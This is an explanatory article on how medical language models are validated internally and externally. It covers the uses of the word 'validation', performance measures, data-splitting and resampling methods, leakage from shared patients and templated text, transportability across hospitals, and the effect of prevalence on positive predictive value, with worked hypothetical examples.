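# Internal and external validation of medical language models

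## What validating a medical language model means

A medical language model is a program that takes in medical text, such as a patient's question or a clinic note, and returns more text, a label or a number. Some developers build these models specifically for medicine, while others apply a general model, like those behind ChatGPT, to a medical task. In medicine, validation usually means measuring how well the finished model does its task. In internal validation, researchers measure performance on data from the same source as the development data, which includes everything used to make the system. In external validation, they test the unchanged model on data from a source that wasn't used in development. A source is the place, period and process behind a dataset, such as one hospital's discharge letters from 2018 to 2022.

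Medical statisticians drew this distinction for clinical prediction models before language models existed. These are formulas, such as the Framingham score for heart disease, that estimate a patient's risk from a few facts like age and blood pressure. The makers of a risk formula can usually list the patients whose data went into it. It is much harder to list what went into a language model. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that developers often train these models on large bodies of text that they do not disclose. This can make it difficult to establish that test data came from a different source.

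### How developers build one, and what for

Most models that write text begin with pretraining. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word from the words before it. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) note in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* that this allows a single model to take on a wide range of healthcare tasks. The text may come from the open web, biomedical papers, conversations between patients and clinicians, or electronic health records. According to *Understanding Large Language Models in Healthcare*, a 2025 guide to reading this literature, models trained on different data are likely to differ in how well they perform different tasks.

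Some models are then fine-tuned. *Prompt Engineering Paradigms for Medical Applications*, a 2024 scoping review, defines fine-tuning as retraining the weights of a pretrained model on new samples. These samples are often labeled. For example, a hospital might supply a few thousand of its own letters, each marked for whether the patient had an infection. Chatbot developers add two more rounds of training, first on questions paired with good answers (instruction tuning) and then on rankings of competing answers (alignment).

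Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user writes an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model responds to it. According to the 2025 guide, most models in published healthcare research have been used more or less "out of the box", with little work on the prompt. When researchers do work on the prompt, the cases they try it on become development data too. A team that rewrites its instruction until it succeeds on fifty letters has fitted the system to those letters.

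A test also requires a fixed model. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and a vendor may update a model from month to month. McKinney and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to specify a locked version of the model and to keep settings constant, including temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. A fully locked model has its weights, prompt, settings and decision thresholds fixed before the test begins.

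The medical tasks differ a good deal in how easily anyone can mark the results. Gallifant and colleagues sort them into categories, and five groups cover most of the ground:

- Answering questions, from multiple-choice exam items to messages that patients send their doctors.
- Extracting facts from notes, such as the drugs or diagnoses that a note names.
- Classifying text, for instance deciding whether a sentence in a clinic note mentions a patient's housing or other social circumstances.
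- Predicting outcomes, such as death after a stay in intensive care.
- Drafting text, which includes writing a clinic note from a recording of the visit and turning a discharge summary into plain language.

For a classification task, researchers can compare each output with a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, and count the matches. A drafted note has no single correct version. Two good doctors would write it differently, and automated measures that count shared words can give a high score to a draft with a false statement in it. (Gallifant and colleagues put multiple-choice questions under classification for a related reason: the model only has to pick a label.)

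### Three meanings of "validation"

The word itself causes trouble, because three groups of people use it for three different activities.

In machine learning, validation is a step in building the model, but in medicine it usually means the final test. Machine learning developers commonly train on one part of their data, use a second part, the "validation set", to choose between versions and settings (called tuning), and test the final version on a third. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) quotes papers that use the word in each sense. One team split its cases into 400 for training, 45 "for validation" and 95 for an independent test. Another chose its best model on a "tuning set" and then measured performance on a "validation set". A reader who applied the first team's meaning to the second paper would mistake its final result for an intermediate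 one.

Kim and colleagues examined 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images, all of which used the word "validation" for some stage of development or testing. It meant tuning alone in 118 papers (59%), testing alone in 74 (37%), and both in 9. Usage hardly differed by type of journal, with 59% of papers in medical journals and 58% in the rest using the word for tuning. These were imaging papers, mostly from 2018, so the proportions may be different for language models, but the risk to the reader is the same. Developers pick the version that does best on the tuning data, so its score on those data overstates its performance. If a paper reports that score as "validation accuracy", readers can mistake it for the result of a proper test.

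The third meaning of validation is approval for use, which is close to how regulators use the word. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before manufacturers may sell them. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses the definition of validation from the device regulations of the time: objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning. It also counts the checks during tuning that AI developers often call "internal testing" as "development", so that phrase can be misunderstood too.

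A validation study can give a regulator evidence, but readers easily mistake that evidence for the regulator's approval. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, complain that people wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use. A flawless validation study can show that a model performs poorly, and many models that have undergone validation do. Because performance varies with time and place, no study can prove that a model is valid always and everywhere.

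In September 2026 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in a regulated way. FDA was still gathering views on how to judge such devices, and its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no expectations about evidence. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency does make clear that a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the general model underneath it. A good exam score for the general model would therefore not be enough.

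In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out a 27-item checklist of what papers on clinical prediction models should report. They state that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, and they use "evaluation" instead of "validation" to avoid ambiguity. But one checklist item still concerns whether a study describes "development or validation", and the glossary defines internal validation as evaluating a model's performance "on the same population on which the model was developed". The glossary has no entry for external validation.

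That definition needs some care when the data are documents. Two hospitals in one city may treat much the same population but use very different templates and abbreviations in their letters. The change in templates can cause a model to make errors even if the patients are identical. Collins and colleagues, in the article on prediction models, use a stricter test that suits language models better. They call validation internal when it uses the same data, or the same data source, as development.

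### Measures of performance

Researchers usually reduce a model's results to a few standard measures. In *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) use a small radiology example to show why one measure is seldom enough. Of 100 test cases, 10 have the condition. The model flags 15 cases, 5 of them correctly, so it misses 5 real cases, raises 10 false alarms and correctly leaves 80 cases unflagged.

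| Measure | Definition | Result in the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model labels correctly | 85 of 100, or 0.85 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of the cases with the condition that the model flags | 5 of 10, or 0.50 |
| Specificity | Share of the cases without the condition that the model leaves unflagged | 80 of 90, or 0.89 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of the flagged cases that really have the condition | 5 of 15, or 0.33 |
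| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is low if either one is low | 0.40 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random case with the condition gets a higher score from the model than a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Needs the model's scores |
| Calibration | Agreement between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies: of the cases it rates at 0.8, about 80% should have the condition | Needs the model's probabilities |

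A model can have an accuracy of 0.85 and still miss half the patients who have the condition. The problem is worse for rare conditions. McKinney and colleagues describe a set of notes in which 5% document a condition. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate on that set but never finds a case.

Positive predictive value has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common the condition is. If half of the 100 cases had the condition, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, positive predictive value would rise from 0.33 to about 0.82 with no improvement in the model. The make-up of the patients or documents in a dataset is called its case mix. A difference in case mix can shift some measures between two hospitals even when the model handles each kind of case equally well at both.

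Many models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots this trade-off across every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number. In McKinney and colleagues' view, if clinicians will see only a yes or a no, the measures at the chosen threshold should take precedence over AUROC, and researchers should fix that threshold in advance. Calibration matters most when a clinician sees the probability itself. McKinney and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to be overconfident.

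### Hospital A and Hospital B

An invented example shows how internal and external validation differ. Hospital A wants to find the discharge letters that record a bleeding complication. Clinicians read a large batch of past letters and mark each one yes or no. These marks are the reference standard. The research team holds out some of the letters as a test set. It fine-tunes a general language model on the rest, uses some of those to choose the prompt and the threshold, and then locks the model.

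On the held-out letters from Hospital A, the model agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time. The team then tests the locked model at Hospital B, whose letters played no part in developing it. Clinicians there have marked a batch of letters by the same rules, and the model agrees with them on 85%. The first accuracy figure comes from internal validation and the second from external validation, but either might appear in a paper's abstract as "the model was validated".

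Neither figure measures how many bleeds the model missed. If one letter in ten at Hospital A recorded a bleed, a program that flagged nothing would also score 90%. Even if the team reports good sensitivity too, the held-out test still depends on the development data representing what the model will process in clinical use. Kulkarni and colleagues state this premise explicitly and add that it is often false in practice.

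From the 90%, the team may be able to conclude that the model finds bleeding complications in discharge letters generally, or only that it found them in letters from Hospital A in the years they sampled. It is also unclear whether 85% at one other hospital, Hospital B, supports a claim about hospitals in general or only about that hospital.

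## Internal validation: testing on held-out data from the same source

The 90% that Hospital A's team measured estimates how well the model would do on other discharge letters from the same hospital and years. Internal validation alone can't show how well it would do at other hospitals or in other years. Methods of internal validation differ in how they divide the available cases between building the model and testing it.

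### Forms of internal validation

The crudest method is to test a model on the cases it learned from. Statisticians call the result apparent performance. It is usually higher than the model's performance on new cases, and the difference is called optimism. Optimism arises because the model fits chance patterns in its development cases along with the real ones, and the chance patterns do not recur.

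Collins and colleagues measured optimism with data from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They predicted these deaths from four clinical variables (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten variables that were noise. A model built on all the patients had a c statistic (here the same as AUROC) of 0.815. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes between 200 and 10,000 patients, built a model on each sample and measured its apparent performance. In small samples the apparent c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, so a team with 200 patients could have reported near-perfect discrimination through luck and overfitting alone. In very large samples the optimism was negligible.

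Most teams therefore hold back some cases for testing. In a random split, they might use 70% of cases for development and 30% for testing. Collins and colleagues also tried this on CRASH-2. With 200 patients, they used 140 to develop the model and 60 to test it. At the trial's death rate, only about nine of those 60 would have died. The test scores varied widely and tended to fall below 0.815, because 140 patients were too few to develop a good model and 60 were too few to measure its performance well.

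Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing. The team divides the data into k equal groups, usually five or ten, builds a temporary model on all groups but one, and tests it on the group left out. The team repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages the k scores and builds the final model on all the data. The average measures how well the model-building procedure performs, since the final model is not tested separately.

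Bootstrapping estimates the optimism and subtracts it:

1. Build the model on all n cases and measure its apparent performance.
2. Draw n cases at random from the original data, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on this bootstrap sample. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original data, and take the difference.
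4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500).
5. Subtract the average difference from the apparent performance.

As a formula, with B bootstrap samples:

corrected score = apparent score − (1/B) × Σ (score on bootstrap sample − score on original data)

Suppose the apparent c statistic is 0.86, and the bootstrap models average 0.88 on their own samples and 0.81 on the original data. The optimism is the difference between those averages, 0.07, and subtracting it from 0.86 gives a corrected value of 0.79. In the CRASH-2 simulation, bootstrap correction came closer to the large-sample value than the random split did.

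A team can also split the data by hospital, or by time, training on older records and testing on newer ones. Internal-external cross-validation leaves out one hospital or region at a time until each has served as the test set. Developers used this method to test the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that an adult with covid-19 will deteriorate, with data on 74,944 people from nine regions of the UK. They built the model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and then rotated the held-out region. The c statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This method would have exposed a failure in one region, whereas a random split would have averaged that region's results with the others.

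### What the inference requires

The step from a held-out score to a claim about the model depends on three premises:

- The test cases come from the source in the same way as the development cases, and so do the further cases that the claim is about.
- No information about the test cases reached the model during development.
- The reference standard is sound.

If all three conditions hold, the score estimates performance on further cases from that source. The conditions are fairly easy to check for a formula that takes one row of numbers per patient, but each is harder to satisfy with clinical text.

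Sampling often goes wrong when the condition is rare. Labeling notes is slow, so teams select notes that are likely to mention it. Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, chose primary care notes from Manitoba written around the time a patient switched drugs. Of their 1,085 notes, 355 recorded an adverse drug event, and the best model reached an average F1 of 72.5% on the held-out notes. The team then estimated how the model would perform across all encounters, assuming a true rate below 0.1%. For every 100,000 encounters, it would find about 74 real events and raise about 14,300 false alarms, a positive predictive value of about 0.5%. The held-out score did not reveal this problem because the test notes, like the training notes, were unrepresentative of the clinics' ordinary notes.

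The timing of notes can cause a similar mismatch. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on critical care, discusses models that predict death from notes. Notes from a patient's last days may mention comfort care or bereavement support, so a model can score well by detecting a decision clinicians have already made. Held-out notes contain the same language, so this shortcut also raises the model's score on an internal test. The paper recommends using only notes written before the prediction, and also reporting results without the final 24 and 48 hours of each stay.

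### Shared patients and copied text

Most patients in a hospital's records have more than one note. If a team splits the notes at random, one patient's notes can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model may recognize the patient instead of the condition. *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018) describes a note-writing model whose developers put each patient in exactly one set for this reason. Splitting by hospital stay is not enough, because a patient can have more than one stay. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) found that a split by stay, the convention in the work they were auditing, left 24 intensive care patients in both training and test data. They split the data again by patient and did not reuse any of the old results.

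It is less clear how much shared patients inflate scores on clinical notes. In the Manitoba study, 18 of the 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training set. When Katz and colleagues removed those 18 notes, the average F1 of all nine models rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, so there was no sign that memorization had inflated the scores. In *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Turkish language model to sort reports by urgency. Its F1, averaged over three urgency classes, was 0.91 on an ordinary random split and 0.87 when they kept each patient's reports together. But each test set had only 40 reports, so the two accuracies, 92.5% and 90%, differ by a single report.

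In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) tested models that extract protein interactions from biomedical research text, using ten-fold cross-validation on the same dataset in two ways. BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers, had an F1 of 77.9 when they assigned passages to folds at random, but 64.4 when they kept all passages from each document in one fold. Two other models lost 13 and 14 points. Under the random split, test passages were also far more similar to their closest match in the training data. In Manitoba, by contrast, removing test notes that had a companion note in training made little difference, perhaps because only 8% of them had one. A dataset with many notes per patient would be closer to the protein case.

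Clinical notes often repeat text from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from one American health system for runs of ten words that had appeared earlier in the same patient's record. Half of the words (50.1%) belonged to such runs. Splitting the data by patient keeps these copied passages together, in either the training set or the test set.

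Splitting the data by patient does not keep the same template text from appearing in both the training and test sets, because templates recur across patients. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that at one academic medical center in 2018, templates supplied an average of 55.9% of the text in a note. Clinicians had copied another 14.7% and typed the remaining 29.4%.

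Whether a shared template counts as leakage depends on what the test score is meant to show. A model that relies on the wording of a hospital's note template will keep doing well at that hospital until the template changes. The internal score is correct for that hospital and is misleading only if taken as a measure of general ability to read notes. Repetition that comes from how researchers built the dataset is a different case. Elangovan and colleagues cite work on emrQA, a set of questions about medical records in which many questions follow the same pattern. Models did significantly worse when all questions with the same pattern were kept together in either the training set or the test set.

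The same reasoning applies to patients. In *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020), the researchers split health records by date and let the same person appear in several sets. That is defensible if the hospital will use the model on returning patients, but the results would be poor evidence of how well it works on new ones.

### Labels from one team

A model trained on one team's labels also learns that team's labeling habits, which the held-out labels share. In the Manitoba study, two pharmacy students read the notes together and marked possible drug events even where the treating clinician had not suspected one. Because they worked together, the study had no agreement rate to report. Another pair might have counted different cases as possible drug events, and the held-out test could not have detected the difference.

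Experts can disagree widely. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding. In another study, radiologists agreed on 41.8% of X-rays after their first independent readings and on 96.8% after discussing the disputed ones. Discussion makes labels more consistent, but radiologists can still agree on a wrong label.

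Some labels partly reflect how clinicians fill in forms. The physicians in Fracarolli and Riezler's study completed a daily questionnaire about infection and organ function on a tablet that showed their previous answers. The task was to predict the next day's answers. Copying the previous day's form was 96.2% accurate, slightly more accurate than the model with the best F1. One fine-tuned forecasting model had in effect learned to copy, since its predictions differed from the previous day's answers in only 2 of 281,952 cells. The data cannot show whether answers stayed the same because patients were stable or because physicians did not update them. These were structured forms, but clinicians also copy free-text notes forward, so accuracy on a similar task using notes is hard to interpret without the score for copying.

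### Repeated use of the test set

Researchers can also leak information from the test set by using it to choose a prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 test letters, and each prompt would be right on 80% of letters in the long run. If the prompts make their errors independently, the highest score will be about 87% on average. Prompts for one model tend to fail on the same letters, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the score would still tend to be too high. Collins and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which researchers who dislike a result split the data again until they get a better one.

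*A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning*, a paper on predicting metabolic pathways, describes published code that scored the model on the test set after every pass through the training data. The code's developers reported the best of those scores.

The remedy is to set aside cases that nobody uses until the final test. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes this design for a system that extracts facts from discharge summaries. The researchers revised their prompts on 200 notes, refined them on another 150, and then ran a single test on 150 more. All the notes came from one database, so the test was internal.

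### The dispute over random splits

Collins and colleagues regard a random split as a mistake in most cases, though many papers present it as a strength. They argue that splitting a small dataset leaves too few cases to build a good model and too few to test it, while splitting a very large one is unnecessary because apparent performance is already close to the truth. They also object when researchers call the two parts "independent", since both come from the same source. Steyerberg (2018), in *Validation in prediction research*, accepts that a split gives an unbiased estimate but calls it inefficient. He considers optimism negligible when a dataset has more than 100,000 events, such as deaths, and the model uses fewer than 100 predictors.

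Many researchers have not followed this advice. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a 2022 review, found that 25 of 62 studies used a split sample, more than used any other method.

Collins and colleagues allow an exception for models that take too much computing to rebuild hundreds of times. A split may then be necessary, and they strongly recommend very large development and test sets.

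Fine-tuned language models usually meet the computing condition but not the size condition. Ülgen and colleagues had only 315 training reports but lacked the computing power to train each version of their model more than once. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, a 2026 scoping review, found that teams generally split their data at random, with a median of 838 documents for training and 300 for testing. Even a small language model has around a hundred million weights, so these datasets are far from Steyerberg's 100,000 events and 100 predictors. The exception may justify the split, but a test on 300 documents still gives an imprecise estimate of performance.

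Bootstrapping can also overstate the performance of such models, because a bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the original cases. A model that memorizes its training cases perfectly and gets 70% of new cases right would score 100% on its own bootstrap sample and about 89% on the original data, most of which it has already seen. The estimated optimism would be 11 points. Subtracting that from 100% gives a corrected score of 89%, when the true figure is 70%. The correction works well for a regression with 14 predictors, which cannot memorize thousands of patients.

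Cross-validation avoids this error because it never scores a model on its own training cases. It needs five or ten rounds of training instead of 500; Elangovan and colleagues ran ten with BioBERT. For fine-tuned models of that size, cross-validation that keeps all of a patient's cases in one group is the better choice. For much larger models, a single split by patient may be the only practical option, and the test set should then be as large as possible.

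The objection about waste is weaker when a team only writes a prompt. A few dozen letters may be enough to write it, which leaves the rest for testing. Resampling would also be impractical because a person would have to rewrite the prompt from scratch for every sample.

### Splits by time or hospital

Authors disagree about whether a test on later records, or on another hospital's records, from the same dataset counts as internal or external validation. Collins and colleagues class both as internal when the split happens during development. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), who reviewed 70 guidance papers in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, list validation by time and by place as external, though they note that some authors consider a test on a later period weak and that it can be seen as a form of data splitting. *Prognosis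 and prognostic research*, a 2009 article, calls a test on later patients from the same hospital "external in time" and places it between internal and external validation. According to *Validated Pretreatment Prediction Models for Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy*, a 2023 review, the original 2015 TRIPOD statement also treats splits by time or hospital as intermediate.

These choices affect how many studies a review counts as externally validated. The 2022 oncology review counted 14, including three that tested on data from a different period and two that tested on data from a different place. *From assistant to collaborator*, a 2026 review of AI in kidney disease, counted a later dataset as external if it was collected separately, even at the same hospital, but counted a time split within one dataset as internal.

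That last rule fits the definition of a source as the place, period and process behind a dataset. When a team splits a single dataset, the same people gathered, cleaned and labeled all of it, and they could look at all of it while building the model. Data collected separately at the same hospital in another year is external in period but not in place.

Researchers also disagree about whether to split by time at all. Collins and colleagues advise against it during development, because a model built on the older records may be out of date, while one built on the newer records is tested on older ones. The developers of the 2020 health-record model chose a time split because records change over the years, and they expected a more realistic estimate than from a split by patient alone. Their reasoning is stronger for text, because a new template can abruptly change how every note is written.

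Ülgen and colleagues' study shows why a paper should state exactly how its two sets of data differed. They also tested their model on 39 reports from 2022, a year before their main data began, and called this an external evaluation. The average F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.87 on the split by patient. The reports came from the same hospital, but different physicians labeled them, so the drop could be due to the year, the labelers or chance.

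## External validation: testing on clinical material from elsewhere

External validation requires testing an unchanged model on data from a new source, but authors disagree about what counts as new. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, require data from institutions that contributed nothing to training, which would rule out the 39 older ultrasound reports in the Turkish study. Under a looser definition, the share of externally validated models in *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of seven models for an infection linked to dialysis, would rise from 14% to 43%.

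Keeping a model unchanged is also demanding. *Interpretable machine-learning risk stratification at the time of diagnosis for 3-year mortality* (2026) describes a test of American prostate cancer models on 150 men from one hospital in Wuhu, China. The researchers did not refit or recalibrate the models, kept the original cut points between risk groups, and confirmed that their code reproduced the models' earlier American results. However, the models' only category for Asian patients was the American registry's "Asian or Pacific Islander", and nobody knew whether that category meant the same thing for men in mainland China.

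With a language model, testers can easily break the condition for external validation by accident. If staff at Hospital B reword the prompt after reading some of the hospital's letters, they are testing a new system that they helped to build.

### Degrees of external validation

External tests vary in how much their data differ from the development data. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) describe a range that begins with later patients at the same hospital and continues through other hospitals and countries to other care settings, such as general practice instead of a hospital, and other populations, such as children instead of adults. They had risk formulas in mind, so their range does not include a change of language or document type. The table adds both and applies the wider range to Hospital A's model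 for finding bleeding complications, assuming the team built it on discharge letters from 2018 to 2022.

| What changes | Example of test material | Likely causes of new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Hospital A's discharge letters from 2025 | New templates, drugs and staff |
| Hospital | Hospital B's discharge letters | Different abbreviations, record software and patients |
| Country or language | Discharge letters from abroad | Different drug names and units, or an entirely different vocabulary |
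| Care setting | Notes from general practice | Milder and rarer bleeds, shorter notes |
| Document type | Hospital A's radiology reports | A bleed appears as a finding on a scan, not as a diagnosis |

The order is only rough. A new record system could make Hospital A's letters differ more from its earlier ones than letters from a neighboring hospital with the same templates do. Several things can also change at once. General practice notes from another country differ from Hospital A's letters in at least three ways, and a lower score would not show which difference caused it.

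The number of test sites also matters. *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, a 1999 article by Justice, Covinsky and Berlin, proposed a hierarchy of validation levels for systems that predict how patients will fare. As the website Medical Algorithms summarizes it, internal validation is level 0, a test at a second location is level 2, and level 5 requires multiple locations, groups and time intervals.

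Readers can judge how much the test data differ from the development data only if a paper describes both. In the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, Gallifant and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the source, languages and countries of origin of the data, and the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation.

### Reproducibility and transportability

Justice and colleagues separated two things that a test on new patients can measure. Reproducibility is accuracy in new patients from the same population as the development patients. Transportability is accuracy in patients from a different but plausibly related population. Internal validation can measure only reproducibility. Debray and colleagues point out that external validation may not measure transportability either. If two hospitals treat nearly identical patients, a test at the second may show little more than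 a good internal validation would have.

They propose checking this by comparing the case mix of the two datasets. One method is to build a second model, called a membership model, to predict which dataset each patient came from, using the same predictors as the original model plus the outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the membership model cannot distinguish the two groups, so the test measured reproducibility. A higher value means that the groups differ and the test is more informative about transportability.

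The other method compares the log-odds of the risks that the original model assigns to patients in each dataset. A difference in the averages suggests that one group is at higher risk overall. A wider spread in one dataset means that its patients vary more, which makes it easier to rank them correctly.

Debray and colleagues tried both methods on a model that estimates the probability of a blood clot in the leg. They developed it on primary care patients and tested it on three other datasets.

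| | Development | Similar primary care sample | Different primary care sample | Hospital sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Share with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of the membership model | n/a | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large (ideal value 0) | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |

The hospital sample had almost the same share of patients with clots as the development data, but the membership model could still tell its patients from the development patients fairly well. For example, 13% of the hospital patients had cancer, compared with 6% in the development data. A reader who compared only the share of patients with clots would have picked the wrong dataset as the closest match.

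In the similar primary care sample, the test mainly measured reproducibility. The model ranked patients nearly as well as before but overestimated their risk, with the actual odds of a clot about 0.6 times the predicted odds. In the other two samples, AUROC rose because the patients varied more. This is reasonable evidence of transportability, but the model underestimated risk in the hospital sample, where the actual odds were about 1.9 times the predicted odds. A hospital could correct much of this error by adjusting the model's baseline and the spread of its predictions, without rebuilding it.

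The membership model requires patient-level development data, which outside researchers often lack. Debray and colleagues suggest using published averages instead, though these can hide subtle differences.

A simple classifier trained to tell Hospital A's letters from Hospital B's might succeed by relying on the letterhead. A high score would then show that the documents differ without showing that the patients do. It makes sense to run one comparison on the text, with names and letterheads removed, and another on patient characteristics such as age and diagnosis.

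The terms are not quite settled. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses "transportability" only for applying a model to a separate population. By this definition, applying a model from Manchester's hospitals to all British hospitals tests generalizability, because Manchester's patients belong to the larger group, while applying it to general practice tests transportability. Under the older definition, both could count as transportability if the patients differed enough.

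### What differs between sources

Hospitals that apply the same admission criteria still see different patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries. Mean patient age ranged from 43 to 56 among the nine largest centers. All the models in that study had a higher AUROC at specialist cancer centers than elsewhere. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank, so a model's AUROC can fall even if nothing is wrong with the model. In a test of 104 cardiovascular models, this effect explained about a third of the drop in AUROC at external validation.

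Unlike a risk formula, a language model can be affected by a hospital's writing style. "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination, and "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A model may be tuned on letters from one hospital that use only one of these meanings. Hospitals also write negative statements differently. If Hospital B's template prints "Bleeding: none" by default, a model that relies on the word "bleeding" will raise false alarms that it never raised at Hospital A.

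Record software affects both text and coded data. Ploddi and colleagues mention that hospitals' record platforms can define codes differently. Local processes can also give a model clues that have little to do with disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 in a random held-out set. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and other characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner, the priority of the order and similar details, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. A language model could pick up the same kind of clue from a form that one ward uses only for patients with suspected bleeding.

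A model sometimes fails at a new hospital because care differs there. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a large hospital that builds a system to predict a contagious bowel infection. The system works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because only the large hospital has a program to control antibiotic use. The system's predictions relied on the effects of that program, although no one had listed it as an input.

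Finally, the two hospitals may define a label differently. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether patients with ovarian tumors used hormonal therapy. The recorded rate ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. A follow-up survey found that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed on the definition. If Hospital B's clinicians counted a large bruise as a bleeding complication and Hospital A's did not, the model would score lower at Hospital B because it had learned Hospital A's definition. The team could check for such differences by having one group of clinicians label a sample of letters from both hospitals.

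A low external score therefore needs investigation before anyone attributes it to the model. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review of prediction models in oncology, recommends comparing the two datasets on case mix, measurement, treatment, outcome definitions and missing data. It also recommends reporting results by subgroup to locate the problem.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

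Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition. In the radiology example, a higher prevalence raised positive predictive value with no change in the model, and two hospitals can differ in the same way. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% at both hospitals. Bleeding complications appear in 20% of Hospital A's letters but only 5% of Hospital B's. In 1,000 letters from each, the results would be:

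| | Hospital A (20%) | Hospital B (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a bleed | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Letters without a bleed | 800 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 45 of 140, or 32% |
| Accuracy | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |

In general, where p is the prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

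accuracy = sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p)

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, p drops out of the second formula, so accuracy stays at 90% whatever the prevalence. If a paper reported only accuracy, the model would appear to work equally well at both hospitals. But about two in three flags are right at Hospital A and only about one in three at Hospital B, where staff might soon stop reading them.

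A gap of this kind is plausible. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at specialist centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at other centers. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 76% at the specialist centers and 50% at the others.

Probabilities shift as well. Suppose the model is well calibrated at Hospital A and gives a letter a 50% chance of recording a bleed, which is odds of 1 to 1. If only the prevalence differs, the correct odds at Hospital B are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the two hospitals' baseline odds:

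1 × (0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.21

That is a probability of about 17%. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can make this correction without retraining anything.

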